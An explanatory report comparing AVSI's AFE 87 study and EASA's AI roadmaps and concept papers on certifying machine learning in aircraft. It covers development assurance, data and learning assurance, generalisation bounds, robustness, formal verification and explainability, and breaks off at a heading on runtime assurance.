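# AVSI's AFE 87 report and EASA's guidance on machine learning in aviation

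## The two organisations and the certification problem they address

An aviation authority must certify an aircraft, including its software, before it may carry passengers. Since 2020, two lines of work have dealt with software that contains machine learning, where behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. *AFE 87* (Redman, Ward and Carrico, 2020) reports the findings of a project at the Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute (AVSI), a research cooperative at Texas A&M University. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft for the EU, published the first version of its Artificial Intelligence Roadmap in the same year, followed by detailed guidance and, in November 2025, a regulatory proposal. Both start from the problem that authorities trust airborne software because of how engineers specified, wrote and checked it, but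 a neural network does not go through those steps in the usual form.

### How avionics earn approval

US airworthiness rules for aeroplanes and helicopters require installed equipment to perform its intended function under all foreseeable operating conditions. Engineers can use a failure rate to help show that a pump or valve meets this requirement. Software does not wear out. Its design errors are present from the start and take effect whenever the right combination of inputs occurs, so nobody can put a credible failure rate on it. Authorities therefore accept development assurance instead, in which the manufacturer shows that the software is acceptably free of design errors by controlling and checking how its engineers developed it. The main guidelines are ARP4754A for aircraft and their systems, DO-178C for software and DO-254 for electronic hardware.

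The work begins with engineers listing what each system does and grading how severe the effects would be if it failed or gave false information. A function whose failure could be catastrophic gets development assurance level A. Levels B, C and D cover hazardous, major and minor effects, and level E covers functions whose failure would have no effect on safety. The level determines how much evidence the developer must provide. Under DO-178C, level A software has to meet 71 objectives, level D software 26 and level E software none.

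Much of that evidence consists of recorded links between requirements and code. Engineers break a system requirement down into high-level software requirements, then into low-level requirements detailed enough to code from, and then into source code, and they record each connection. The links show that every requirement has an implementation and that every piece of code has a reason to exist. Testers write tests from the requirements and then measure which parts of the code those tests exercised, which is called structural coverage analysis. At level C the tests must run every statement. At level B they must also take every decision both ways, and at level A they must also show that each condition inside a decision can change the decision's outcome by itself. Code that no test reaches points to a missing test, a missing requirement or a function nobody asked for, and the developer has to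 resolve it.

### Why a trained network does not fit

An aircraft might have a function that finds the runway in the image from a nose camera and passes its position to the landing guidance. A hand-written version might search for long straight edges, pair those that converge, and compare each pair with the runway's known dimensions. One low-level requirement could be to discard any pair that converges at an angle outside a stated range. A reviewer can find the line of code that does this, and a tester can supply a pair just outside the range and check whether the program rejects it.

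In the machine learning version, engineers collect images with the runway marked and let a training algorithm adjust the network's weights, the numbers that set how strongly each node influences the next, until the output matches the markings. The source code that runs the finished network is short. It multiplies, adds, applies a simple function and repeats this for each layer. Engineers can easily trace that code to requirements, but the code would be the same if the network had learned to find taxiways. The weights make the network a runway detector, and no weight stands for the angle of convergence. Redman and colleagues write that one can extract the weights and connections, but the information "does not describe the intended behavior", so a reverse trace from the network to its requirements is impossible.

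Coverage analysis fails in a more misleading way, because it still produces a good score. A single photograph can make the program run nearly every line of its code, so the tests approach full statement coverage before they have shown anything about how the program handles runways. Redman and colleagues compare this to judging several operating systems by measuring coverage of the hypervisor, the software that hosts them on one machine. Researchers have tried measuring the share of neurons that a set of tests activates, but each group defined its own criterion and none properly related it to the established criteria.

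So the usual safeguard against unintended functions is gone. Suppose the network learned to rely on the dark tyre marks in the touchdown zone, because nearly every runway in the training images had them. It would pass a test on similar images but could miss a freshly resurfaced runway, and a reviewer would find no odd branch in the code that revealed the problem. The clause about foreseeable conditions adds to the difficulty, because rain, icing, snow, dust, low sun, an unusual viewing angle or a scratched lens all change the picture, and Redman and colleagues note that the list can be infinite. They propose limiting the function's operation to the conditions its training and verification covered. The car industry calls such a set of conditions an operational design domain, and Redman and colleagues thought the idea could easily extend to aviation.

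AVSI's AFE 87 report concluded that certification of safety-critical systems with machine learning components was "unattainable using existing certification tools and processes". The argument is convincing for the low-level requirements and coverage objectives of DO-178C. It is less convincing on repeatability, where the report warns that even a network with fixed weights may not be trusted because engineers do not fully understand its internal states. Such a network produces the same output for the same image every time if it runs the same arithmetic on the same hardware, but nobody can tell from the weights what output it will produce for an image it has not yet seen.

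### AVSI and the AFE 87 project

AVSI runs joint research for aerospace companies and agencies, and it labels its projects "AFE", for Authorization for Expenditure. Ten organisations took part in AFE 87 alongside AVSI's own staff: Airbus, Boeing, Collins Aerospace, Embraer, GE Aviation, Honeywell, Saab, Thales, NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Matthew Carrico of Collins Aerospace led the project. The listed contributors include seven FAA employees, who gave the project direct access to a regulator's view, but the report is research and not FAA policy.

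Four certification questions framed the work:

- What performance-based objectives must an applicant satisfy to show that a system with machine learning meets its intended function in all foreseeable conditions, given that those conditions may need bounds?
- How can one determine that a training dataset is correct and complete?
- When does a model need retraining, and how much, for instance after a change of sensor or of network structure?
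- Can a simplex architecture, in which a simple monitor watches a complex function and switches to a safe backup, work for every machine learning application, and under what conditions can it not?

The members divided the project into three parts: a literature search, a study of how the development process would have to change, and a study of runtime assurance, the family of designs that includes the simplex monitor. For the search, they gathered papers informally and ran a structured query through the university's library, then reviewed over 150 for relevance. They found a great deal on machine learning but little on assuring its safety. They concentrated on neural networks because these had the largest body of references, so the focus reflects what researchers had published more than any finding that neural networks suit aircraft best. Most of the members' expertise was in commercial transport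 aircraft.

The AFE 87 project expected the first machine learning systems in commercial aviation to learn only during development and stay fixed in service. This narrowed the certification problem considerably, because it set aside systems that keep learning in flight. To certify one of those, an authority would have to approve behaviour the system has not yet learned.

AVSI approved the report on 5 June 2020. A week later, it announced that its members had agreed to make the report public to stimulate research into new certification methods, and that a follow-on project was already in preparation (AVSI, 2020).

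### EASA's two Roadmaps

EASA set up an internal task force on AI in October 2018, which produced the Roadmap of February 2020. EASA (2020) defined AI broadly, as "any technology that appears to emulate the performance of a human", but concentrated on machine learning because, it argued, traditional approaches cannot assess techniques that learn from data. It foresaw uses such as camera-based detection of other traffic, fuel quantity estimation and predictive maintenance. It also foresaw uses in air traffic management and drones, well beyond the aircraft systems that AFE 87 dealt with.

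The organising idea was trustworthiness, a term EASA took over from an expert group that the European Commission had convened. EASA divided it into four building blocks:

- a trustworthiness analysis, which examines the application and its relation to the people who use it;
- learning assurance, the planned actions that give confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in a data-driven learning process;
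- explainability, which concerns giving people understandable and relevant information on how the system reaches its results;
- safety risk mitigation, for the risk that remains when nobody can open the "black box" far enough.

Three years later, EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (May 2023) widened the plan to include statistical methods and symbolic AI, in which a program draws inferences from an explicit store of knowledge. EASA made this change because aviation's safety standards were pushing some applicants back towards knowledge-based techniques. The new roadmap also replaced the learning assurance building block with a broader "AI assurance" block and made human factors a block of its own.

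### Levels of AI

EASA also grades applications by how people and the system share the work. Its paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities (EASA, 2026) lists four levels. At Level 0, the AI gathers and analyses information without direct contact with a user or any link to a decision. Level 1 AI assists a person, Level 2 AI works in a team with a person, and Level 3 is advanced automation with little or no human intervention in real time. The sub-levels below follow mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blogger's summary of EASA's most recent draft guidance. The applications illustrate the definitions and are not EASA rulings.

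| Level | What the AI does | Who has authority | An application that would fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Sharpens what a person perceives | The person | A display that outlines the runway in a camera image |
| 1B | Helps a person choose a decision or action | The person | A tool that ranks airports for a diversion |
| 2A | Acts to help a person reach that person's goal | The person, who can override the AI | A system that taxis the aircraft along a route the pilot has set |
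| 2B | Pursues a shared goal and shares awareness of the situation | Partly the AI; the person can still override it | A virtual copilot that divides tasks with the pilot as a flight changes |
| 3A | Decides and acts; a person steps in when alerted | The AI | A cargo drone with a remote supervisor |
| 3B | Decides and acts with no person involved | The AI | A cargo drone that flies its route unsupervised |

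These levels measure something different from development assurance levels. A runway display at Level 1A leaves every decision to the pilot, but if it drew the runway in the wrong place in fog, the result could be fatal, and its development assurance level would have to reflect that. In EASA's scheme, an application has a level of each kind, and the depth of scrutiny depends on both.

### The concept papers

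EASA published its detailed guidance in a series of concept papers, which set out objectives for applicants ahead of binding rules. Issue 01 appeared in December 2021 and covered Level 1 machine learning. EASA intended it to show applicants early what the agency might expect of them and to provide a baseline for the higher levels. When the draft came out in spring 2021, Aviation Today (2021) quoted EASA's reasoning that assurance should shift towards the correctness, completeness and representativeness of the data, and towards the learning and its verification. EASA added a step for this to the traditional development cycle, making the cycle W-shaped.

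Issue 02 followed in March 2024. It refined the Level 1 guidance and added Level 2, with the concept of human-AI teaming. According to AIN (2024), it discusses applications including visual guidance and a virtual copilot. Despite the papers' informal status, EASA stated in 2023 that it was already applying Issue 01 and the draft of Issue 02 to certification projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements an authority writes for a product that existing rules do not adequately cover.

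The latest text, Proposed Issue 03, is a consultation draft dated 3 June 2026. EASA (2026) describes it as the last concept paper planned under Roadmap 2.0 and took comments until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning (training by reward), symbolic AI and Level 3, including operations in which the human user is remote or absent. According to mefby, it also covers large language models, with strict limits on how critical their function may be. Redman and colleagues had described reinforcement learning as background six years earlier, using the example of an autopilot that earns reward for steady, level flight, but they gave no separate criteria for certifying it.

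### Direct links between the two

EASA was not a member of AFE 87. The report's list of acronyms includes the FAA and the EU's data protection regulation but not EASA, and the chapters on the state of machine learning and on safety mention neither the agency nor its Roadmap. This is probably because the footnotes in those chapters give retrieval dates from February to July 2019, at least half a year before EASA published anything on the subject that the team could have cited.

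EASA's Roadmap 1.0 came out four months before AVSI approved the AFE 87 report, so it could not have drawn on the finished text. In Roadmap 2.0, which came out after the report, EASA describes how its AI programme came about and mentions its own task force and concept papers, but not AVSI. Whether any of those concept papers cites AFE 87 is an open question. Similar content would not show that EASA used the report, because both groups started from the same avionics standards and could read the same public research on neural networks.

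The companies involved with the two organisations overlap. Airbus, Saab and Thales are European firms that routinely deal with EASA. Boeing has a more specific tie to the agency, as Issue 02 describes an experimental automatic taxiing system that Boeing and EASA studied under a partnership contract, as Inside Unmanned Systems reported. Firms and authorities from both sides of the Atlantic also meet in a joint standards committee on AI in aviation. These links are evidence of contact, and ideas could have passed through any of them, but no document ties a particular EASA objective to AFE 87.

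## From requirements to a trained model: AFE 87's life cycle and EASA's W-shaped process

AVSI's members and EASA replace low-level requirements in broadly the same way. Both keep written requirements at the start and tests on the aircraft's hardware at the end, and put controls on data and training in between. AFE 87 covers this in nine pages, which Redman and colleagues offered as a starting point for discussion. EASA's version, the W-shaped process, takes up nearly forty pages of Issue 02 and has more than thirty numbered objectives.

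### AFE 87's nine steps

1. Engineers write the requirements, including the desired behaviour, the performance and the acceptable margins of error.
2. They build the datasets under strict configuration control, which records every change, and split them into training, test and verification data.
3. They list the types of model that could solve the problem, such as neural networks or support vector machines.
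4. They choose the most suitable type.
5. They train several topologies (particular arrangements of layers and nodes) and modify them until they meet the requirements on the training data.
6. They select the best topology by its accuracy, error margin and performance, and prune the nodes it does not need.
7. They run the test data through the trained model to see whether it still meets the requirements on examples it has not met before.
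8. They generate source code and executable code from the trained model and install it on the target hardware.
9. They run another held-back dataset through the target hardware.

For a runway detector, step 1 would produce ordinary requirements, such as how far the reported runway position may lie from the true one, and others that only a learned function needs. Redman and colleagues want the requirements to cover the training process too, including a criterion for stopping before the network starts to memorise its examples. Reviewers then trace the datasets, model type and topology back to the requirements and record the reasons for each choice. An authority can use these records to trace the requirements down to the topology, but not to the weights.

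Nobody has a complete specification for recognising a car or a pedestrian, but Redman and colleagues conclude that a training set "is not an adequate substitute for a specification". The training data may leave out situations the aircraft will meet, and does not guarantee how the model will handle them.

Pruning can remove more than 90% of a network with little effect on performance. Redman and colleagues liken it to removing dead code, but the comparison is loose. Dead code never runs, so deleting it changes no output, whereas a weak connection can contribute a little to many outputs, and deleting it may change some of them. The test in step 7 addresses this risk because it comes after the pruning.

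### Three uses, and learning in service

AFE 87 separates three uses of machine learning by what ends up on the aircraft. The least troublesome use is as a design aid. Engineers who move a flight control system to a new aircraft have to retune its feedback loops, which takes lengthy simulation, laboratory and flight testing. A learning algorithm could find good settings faster. The aircraft then carries only a conventional controller with those settings, and engineers can check it with established methods such as gain and phase margins.

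In the second use, the aircraft carries the model itself, with its topology, weights and biases fixed before service. The developer has to disable any runtime change to the parameters. The project's members expected this use to come first.

The third use is in-service updates, where experience from operation changes the model. Redman and colleagues give four reasons for caution:

- The developer loses configuration control, because the software in the air is no longer the version the authority approved.
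- New behaviour may emerge that nobody has assessed for safety.
- Crews need consistent behaviour for their training and standard procedures.
- The system may learn the wrong thing.

To illustrate the third reason, if each aircraft in a fleet learned from its own flights, a pilot could find that two aircraft of the same type respond differently to the same approach. Redman and colleagues therefore recommend recertifying every in-service modification before release, at least until the industry has more experience with fixed models. Operators may still collect data in flight. The developer curates the data, retrains the model on the ground, fixes it again, and repeats the verification and validation. This protects the approval, but the recommended flow has no lighter route for a small update.

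EASA's written guidance is stricter than AFE 87. Issue 02 requires the applicant to confirm that the system is not capable of online learning, and EASA will not accept applications that have it at this stage. The practical result is much the same as under AFE 87. Field data can go into the next version of a model but cannot change the version that is flying.

### Where the W came from

EASA developed the W-shaped process with Daedalean, a Swiss start-up working on an autopilot that uses a neural network for image recognition. Their joint report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks*, came out in 2020, the same year as AFE 87. Aviation Week's *EASA Teams On First Guidelines For Machine Learning In Aircraft* described the result as a "learning assurance" framework. The report's use case was a visual landing guidance system, similar to the runway detector, and EASA reused it in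 Issue 01 and Issue 02.

The traditional V-shaped process has requirements down the left side, coding at the bottom and tests up the right. The W has two dips instead of one. Engineers go down through data and training, come up through verification of the trained model, and then go down again to implement it. EASA draws a dotted line across the diagram. Existing development assurance applies above the line, and the applicant follows the new learning assurance steps below it.

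The process applies to what EASA calls an AI/ML constituent, a bounded group of hardware and software that contains at least one model and the conventional code that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. The rest of the system follows an ordinary V-shaped process in parallel.

| Step | What enters | What leaves | What the applicant verifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements and operational design domain | System requirements and operating conditions | Requirements for the constituent, its operational design domain and its data | Correctness, completeness and consistency, by expert review |
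| Data management | Data from identified sources | Training, validation and test sets | Accuracy, completeness, representativeness, traceability and independence |
| Learning process management | Requirements for the constituent | Model architecture, learning algorithm, metrics and expected generalisation bounds | The choices made and the fitness of the training tools |
| Training | Training and validation sets | Trained model and training records | Performance on the validation set and reproducibility of the training |
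| Verification of the trained model | Trained model and test set | Final description of the model | Performance, stability, robustness and generalisation bounds |
| Implementation | Model description and hardware limits | Inference model | The effect of each conversion or optimisation |
| Verification of the inference model | Inference model and test set | Test results for the implemented model | Performance, and agreement with the trained model within set tolerances |
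| Independent verification of data and learning | Datasets and learning records | Confirmation that the learning evidence holds | Whether the data and the learning met their requirements |

The steps are iterative. If the model performs poorly on the validation set, the engineers go back and change it, and if it performs poorly on the test set, they may return to the data.

### Conditions and data

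Redman and colleagues only suggested that aviation could borrow the operational design domain. EASA makes it a formal product of the process and defines conditions at two levels. The operational domain describes the conditions for the whole system, such as altitude and weather. The operational design domain refines these for the constituent and adds conditions that matter to the model, such as image brightness, contrast or blur from a vibrating camera. Its ranges may be narrower, so an aircraft could be approved to land in weather where its runway detector may not be used. The ranges may also depend on one another. For example, the acceptable distance from the runway may shrink in haze.

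According to mefby, EASA's June 2026 draft treats the two domains as a "proxy" for the lost traceability. This proxy is weaker evidence than traceability, because an engineer can show that a wrong output came from an image inside the declared conditions but cannot point to the requirement that the network violated.

The criteria for data show the same difference in detail. The AFE 87 report lists five as a basis for future standards. The data should represent the problem and the domain in which the system will work, and engineers should check inputs for the expected format, for missing or discrepant values and for dependence on other inputs. Elsewhere the report adds that every training example needs a correct label and that the inputs must be available in operation. It leaves the development team to decide how to fill gaps in a recording, for instance by interpolation or with an average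 value.

EASA covers most of the same topics and adds the history of the data. The applicant must be able to trace each dataset to its source, reproduce every operation on it and protect it from corruption in storage and transmission. The applicant may still fill a gap with an average value, but needs a mechanism to ensure that the data meet their quality requirements afterwards. EASA also warns about errors that a check of individual values would miss, such as using one camera for development and a different one in service.

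Completeness and representativeness can conflict. A complete dataset covers every part of the operational design domain, while a representative one contains conditions in the proportions in which they occur. Snow at dawn may be so rare that a representative dataset has almost no examples of it, but the detector still has to work in those conditions. To check completeness, EASA suggests dividing the domain into boxes and counting the examples in each. For example, six conditions with ten ranges each give a million boxes, most of which would be empty in any affordable dataset. EASA accepts that the assessment needs expert judgement and varies from case to case.

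Some features of an image, such as the background to a runway, do not fit into boxes because nobody can list every possibility. For these, EASA adopts a method from the Daedalean study, in which a separate function estimates the probability that a dataset comes from the expected distribution. The function has to score data from inside that distribution high and data from outside it low. The method needs no labels, which makes it easier to check, but the applicant still has to supply convincing examples of both kinds of data. MLEAP, a research project under the EU's Horizon Europe programme, has identified further methods and tools for assessing completeness and representativeness.

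### From the trained model to the aircraft

Engineers usually change a trained model before it is installed on an aircraft. They freeze it, convert it to a format the aircraft's computer can run, and often shrink it, for instance by storing each weight with fewer digits. AFE 87 treats code generation and integration as outside its scope and leaves them to DO-178C and DO-254, except for the final test on the target hardware. EASA requires the applicant to identify every conversion, assess its effect on the model's behaviour, and set tolerances for the difference between the outputs of the trained model and those of the converted one, called the inference model.

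Comparing individual outputs can reveal changes that an overall score does not show. A trained detector and its converted version may each fail on 1% of the test images, but on different images. In that case the conversion has changed the detector's behaviour, and some of the earlier evidence no longer applies. AFE 87's last step would produce the overall score, but the life cycle does not call for a comparison of individual outputs.

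The June 2026 draft keeps the W but broadens its inputs. mefby describes the first half of the W as managing data, scenarios and knowledge, where Issue 02 dealt with data alone. The change follows from the new techniques the draft covers. A reinforcement learning system practises in a simulated environment, so choosing its scenarios is like choosing the images for a runway detector. Redman and colleagues had pointed out the same difference and wanted developers to qualify any simulator used for training across the full range of foreseeable conditions. For a symbolic system, the applicant has to show that the stored knowledge is correct and complete.

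### What each source means by "validation"

The names of the datasets can mislead anyone who compares the two approaches. In machine learning, a validation set is usually the data developers use to choose between candidate models, whereas validation in avionics means checking that the requirements are the right ones. Redman and colleagues warn against confusing these meanings, but their own usage shifts between chapters.

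| What the data are for | AFE 87, overview of machine learning | AFE 87, life cycle | EASA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the weights | Training | Training | Training |
| Choosing between candidate models | Validation | No separate set | Validation |
| Checking the trained model on unseen data | Testing | Test, and in one passage "validation" | Test |
| Checking the software on the target hardware | Not covered | Verification, but "validation" in step 9 | Test |

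The lack of a validation set in AFE 87's life cycle matters more than the labels. Engineers who choose a topology by its score on the training data will tend to favour one that has memorised the examples. If they use the test data to choose instead, those data no longer provide a fair test, because the chosen model's score on them is partly luck. EASA warns that going back to improve a model after seeing the test results may invalidate the test set, in which case the applicant needs a new one.

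AFE 87 has an advantage at the end of the process because it holds back its verification data until the software runs on the aircraft's hardware, so the finished product is tested on new data. EASA uses the same test set for the trained model and the inference model, which suits a direct comparison between the two but doesn't test the inference model on new data.

For safety-related applications, EASA requires that the test set share no data point with the training or validation sets. Read literally, this would allow a developer to put one frame of a landing video in the training set and the next, nearly identical frame in the test set. Splitting the data by flight or by airport would test much better whether the detector can handle a runway it has not seen.

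### How much data a guarantee takes

EASA's most demanding requirements concern generalisation, where the available methods are weakest. The applicant has to state a bound on the generalisation gap and then check it with the test set. This gap is the difference between the error measured during development and the error in operation. The bound is probabilistic, meaning that the gap is smaller than ε with confidence 1 − δ.

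One classical method starts from the training data and the VC dimension, a measure of how complicated a pattern a family of models can fit. In the version that EASA quotes, the gap is below

√[(d × ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N]

where d is the VC dimension and N the number of training examples. As an illustration, take a VC dimension of one million, one million images and a confidence of 99.9%. The bound comes to 0.83, so the detector's error rate in operation could be 83 percentage points worse than in training. Bringing the bound down to 0.01 would take about 124 billion images. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for large neural networks unless the applicant has an unreasonable amount of training data.

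A separate test set offers a way around this, because the complexity of the model stops mattering once the model is fixed. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, then gives the number of test samples needed:

n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

The following figures are again illustrative, not EASA requirements. Suppose each test image counts as either right or wrong, and the applicant wants 99.9% confidence that the true error rate exceeds the measured one by no more than 0.01. The applicant would then need about 34,500 independent samples. Reducing the gap to 0.001 would take about 3.45 million, because the number of samples needed grows a hundredfold when the gap shrinks tenfold.

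The formula assumes that the test samples are independent and come from the same distribution as the images the detector will see in service. A camera running at 30 frames per second records 34,500 frames in about 19 minutes, but frames from one approach show nearly the same scene, so they amount to far fewer independent samples. If the test set has too few images with snow, adding more images with the same mix of conditions will not correct this. mefby reports that the 2026 draft allows for "shadow operations", in which a system runs in real conditions to collect data. This could bring the test closer to actual service, though only for the routes and seasons it covers.

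Hoeffding's inequality also requires more samples than necessary when errors are very rare. If a detector makes no mistakes on about 6,900 independent samples, that is enough to show with 99.9% confidence that its error rate is below 0.001. Even so, testing alone is impractical for the worst accidents. Authorities generally expect a catastrophic failure condition on a large airliner to be rarer than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing that with the same confidence would take about 6.9 billion hours without a failure, or nearly 800,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. Any change to the model would also put in doubt whether the earlier hours still counted as evidence.

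Redman and colleagues reached the same conclusion from research published in 1993 on the reliability of conventional software, which found that testing alone could not feasibly establish the confidence needed for life-critical functions. EASA has therefore limited what it will initially accept. Under Issue 02, a constituent trained on labelled data may not include items at development assurance level A or B. For learning from unlabelled data, where generalisation bounds are even harder to establish, EASA will start with level D.

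## Robustness, explainability and monitoring in operation

A model's average score on a test set does not show how it reacts to small changes in its input, such as those caused by a noisy camera sensor or a wet lens. AFE 87 and EASA both treat robustness to such changes as a separate property that the applicant has to examine.

### Two definitions of robustness

Redman and colleagues define robustness differently for models that produce a number and models that produce a label. For a regressor, a model with a continuous output such as a distance, they limit how far the output may move when the input changes:

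|f(x + Δ) − f(x)| ≤ K‖Δ‖

Here x is the input, Δ is the disturbance, ‖Δ‖ is its size, and K is the model's worst-case gain from input to output.

Suppose a runway detector reports the sideways distance to the runway centreline in metres. Its engineers measure a disturbance by the largest change in any pixel's brightness, and K is 0.5 metres per unit of brightness. Sensor noise that changes each pixel by at most 4 units can then move the reported position by at most 2 metres. Haze that changes pixels by 60 units could move it by up to 30 metres, so the bound offers little protection against haze. The bound limits only the change in the output, so a detector that is 20 metres out on the clean image will still be at least 18 metres out on the one with sensor noise.

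K can be too small. With K at zero, the detector would report the same position for every image. It has to respond when the aircraft drifts off the centreline, so engineers need to know how much a real drift changes the image before they can set K. Redman and colleagues call training a robust regressor "relatively trivial", because known techniques keep the gradient low. This is too optimistic if the technique is a training penalty on steep gradients, which discourages them but does not guarantee a limit. In their appendix, they make the same point about penalties meant to enforce physical laws.

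For a classifier, which chooses between labels, the output must stay the same throughout a neighbourhood of a given example:

f(x + Δ) = f(x) whenever ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε

No useful classifier can meet this condition everywhere. If a photograph with a runway is blended in tiny steps into one without, the classifier's answer has to change from "runway" to "no runway" at some step. The images on either side of that step are almost identical, so the classifier is not robust at either of them. A classifier can avoid such a boundary only by giving every image the same label.

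Engineers can therefore show robustness only around chosen examples, and they have to choose ε, the size of the neighbourhood around each one. A neighbourhood that is too small contains no realistic disturbance, while one that is too large includes images that need a different label, such as one in which a few changed pixels hide a distant runway. Redman and colleagues reviewed two methods for training robust classifiers and found no useful guidance in either on how to choose ε.

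They also argue that the cause of a disturbance hardly matters. In one of their examples, a change with a very small norm turns a classifier's answer from "butterfly" into "hook" or "claw". Someone designed that change to mislead the classifier, but a system that reacts so strongly would be unsafe with a worn sensor too. The definition covers both cases, but their probabilities differ because an attacker searches for the worst disturbance.

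### Stability and robustness in EASA's objectives

EASA's Issue 02 uses "stability" for most of what AFE 87 defines as "robustness", and uses "robustness" only for adverse conditions.

| What changes | EASA's term | Examples | Covered by the AFE 87 definitions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training data or the training set-up | Stability of the learning algorithm | Replaced images, wrong labels, different random starting weights | No |
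| The input, slightly | Stability of the model | Sensor noise | Yes |
| The input, severely or deliberately | Robustness | Snow, fog, inputs from outside the expected distribution, adversarial inputs | Only if the disturbance is small |

The applicant has to verify the model's stability across the whole operational design domain, and then verify stability and robustness again on the inference model. EASA sets no value for K or ε. A classifier cannot keep its output constant across the whole domain, so the applicant would have to show that the label changes only where it should, for instance where the runway becomes too small to make out. EASA suggests adversarial tests for the trained model but does not list them for the inference model. This is a weakness because converting a model can shift the boundaries between labels.

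### What formal verification can prove

Formal verification proves a property for every input in a region, whereas a test checks one image at a time. The two definitions require the former kind of evidence. Redman and colleagues described Reluplex, an algorithm for networks whose neurons pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. Each neuron is in one of two states, and for any fixed combination of states the whole network is linear and easy to analyse. But a network with 300 hidden neurons has 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is too many to check one by one. Reluplex therefore solves the linear constraints first and considers a neuron's two states separately only when it has to.

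Reluplex's developers demonstrated the tool on networks with five inputs, five outputs and 300 hidden neurons, built for the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu. Redman and colleagues noted that even a network for reading handwritten digits, a simple image task, may have 630,016 hidden neurons. They reported that a later tool, ReluVal, was up to 200 times faster than Reluplex and that its successor, Neurify, improved on ReluVal by a factor of 20, but nobody had yet shown that these tools worked on real systems.

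That account is now out of date. Newer verifiers such as α,β-CROWN compute bounds on each layer's output using graphics processors, split the problem where the bounds are too loose, and handle much larger networks than Reluplex could. For image networks, they still usually prove results only about small disturbances to a given picture. In 2024 EASA called formal methods promising for showing robustness but limited to "local evaluations". It also suggested using them to search for inputs that break the model, which engineers could add to the data before retraining. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a project that ran from 2021 to 2024, evaluated current verification methods and concluded that safety-critical use still requires significant advances in assurance and certification.

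Local proofs are less useful for a runway detector than for a collision-avoidance network. The collision-avoidance network has five numerical inputs, so engineers can divide its whole operating range into regions and try to prove a property for each. An image has so many pixels that a new one may lie outside every neighbourhood they have verified. Redman and colleagues reviewed two training methods that produce a certificate for each example found to be robust, but neither could guarantee a certificate for every image, even within the training set.

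### Explanations for different audiences

Explaining why the detector picked one strip of asphalt over another requires more than a proof of stability. EASA's explainability objectives first require the applicant to identify the people who need an explanation, state their expertise and describe what they need.

| Audience | What the explanation should help them do | Typical form |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Find bias and weak areas in the model | Pictures of what parts of the network respond to; maps of influential pixels |
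| Certification authorities | Check for unintended behaviour | Documented results from the same methods |
| Safety investigators | Reconstruct an accident or incident | Recorded inputs, outputs and interactions with the crew |
| Crews | Judge whether a suggestion or action is appropriate | A short reason suited to the task |

EASA treats learning assurance as a prerequisite for explainability, since explaining the output of an unreliable model would achieve little. From Level 1B, it adds requirements on the clarity, relevance, level of detail, timing and validity of explanations given to crews. For Level 1A systems, such as a display that outlines the runway, EASA considers the existing rules for cockpit design sufficient.

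The functions in the next two examples come from EASA, and the details are illustrative. A diversion tool at Level 1B ranks airport A above the nearer airport B. A confidence score of 0.91 would not help the crew much. A relevant explanation would show that the crosswind at B will exceed the aircraft's limit, that A leaves 25 minutes of fuel beyond the reserve, and that both results use the 14:00 forecast. If the crew has just received a newer forecast with lighter winds, they know which part of the ranking to doubt. If there is smoke in the cabin, the explanation should be only one line, because EASA wants concise explanations when time is short.

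At Level 2A, an assistant sets up the aircraft for landing while the crew oversees it. EASA wants the crew to know before it lowers the landing gear, because this changes the aircraft's performance. The assistant might announce that it will lower the gear in ten seconds because the aircraft is six nautical miles from the runway and below the gear's speed limit. If air traffic control has just asked the crew to keep their speed up, they can stop it. The explanation has to arrive while the crew can still override the action, whereas the Level 1 explanation could wait until the pilots read it, since nothing would happen until they acted. In a time-critical situation, EASA sees no benefit in a real-time explanation and allows it to come afterwards.

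EASA also lets the amount of detail in an explanation depend on trust, because a user who trusts the system may accept a shorter one. This conflicts with its warning that users may accept a wrong output without evaluating it, since the crews most inclined to do so would get the least information for spotting the problem. EASA expects this kind of user error to become more likely from Level 1B to Level 2B.

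### Interpretability in AFE 87

Redman and colleagues wrote mostly for developers. They took four types of method from a published survey:

- **Model explanation:** engineers train a simpler model, such as a regression, to imitate the network.
- **Outcome explanation:** the system gives a reason for one particular output, in words or as highlighted pixels.
- **Inspection:** engineers vary the inputs or record which neurons respond, and look for patterns.
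- **Transparent design:** engineers choose a model that people can read from the start, such as a decision tree.

They recommended such methods for design and debugging but warned that these "might not directly provide sufficient evidence for certification". Most of the methods are heuristics, which let a developer test a guess about the model but do not yield hard rules. The warning is sound because an imitation model, for example, can match the network's outputs on every test image while computing them differently, and engineers who study it then learn how the imitation works rather than how the network does. Transparent design avoids this problem, but a decision tree that reads raw pixels is unlikely to find runways well.

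Redman and colleagues illustrate why interpretability matters with a story they present as fact, though their footnote cites a page by Gwern Branwen entitled "The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend". In the story, a military classifier separated enemy tanks from friendly ones in tests but failed in the field. It had learned the weather, because the enemy photographs came from overcast days and the friendly ones from sunny days. Given its source, the story is not evidence of how often networks learn irrelevant features.

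An explanation can also mislead. Redman and colleagues describe work on self-driving cars in which Kim and Canny separated the highlighted regions of an image that influenced the network's output from those that did not. An engineer could do the same for the runway detector by masking the highlighted edges. If the reported position stays the same, the map did not show what the network relied on. EASA requires the applicant to ensure that explanations are valid. It proposes detailed means of compliance for the objectives on relevance and timing, but none for this one.

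AFE 87 offers even weaker evidence that explanations help operators. In experiments with a robot that guided people to emergency exits, people trusted the robot less after it made navigation errors, and a well-timed explanation or apology restored their trust. An apology contains no information about the route, so restored trust does not show that people became better at judging when to follow the robot. A useful test for a crew would measure whether explanations help them reject wrong suggestions and keep right ones. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* still listed human-AI interaction among the subjects that need research.

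### Runtime assurance in AFE 87

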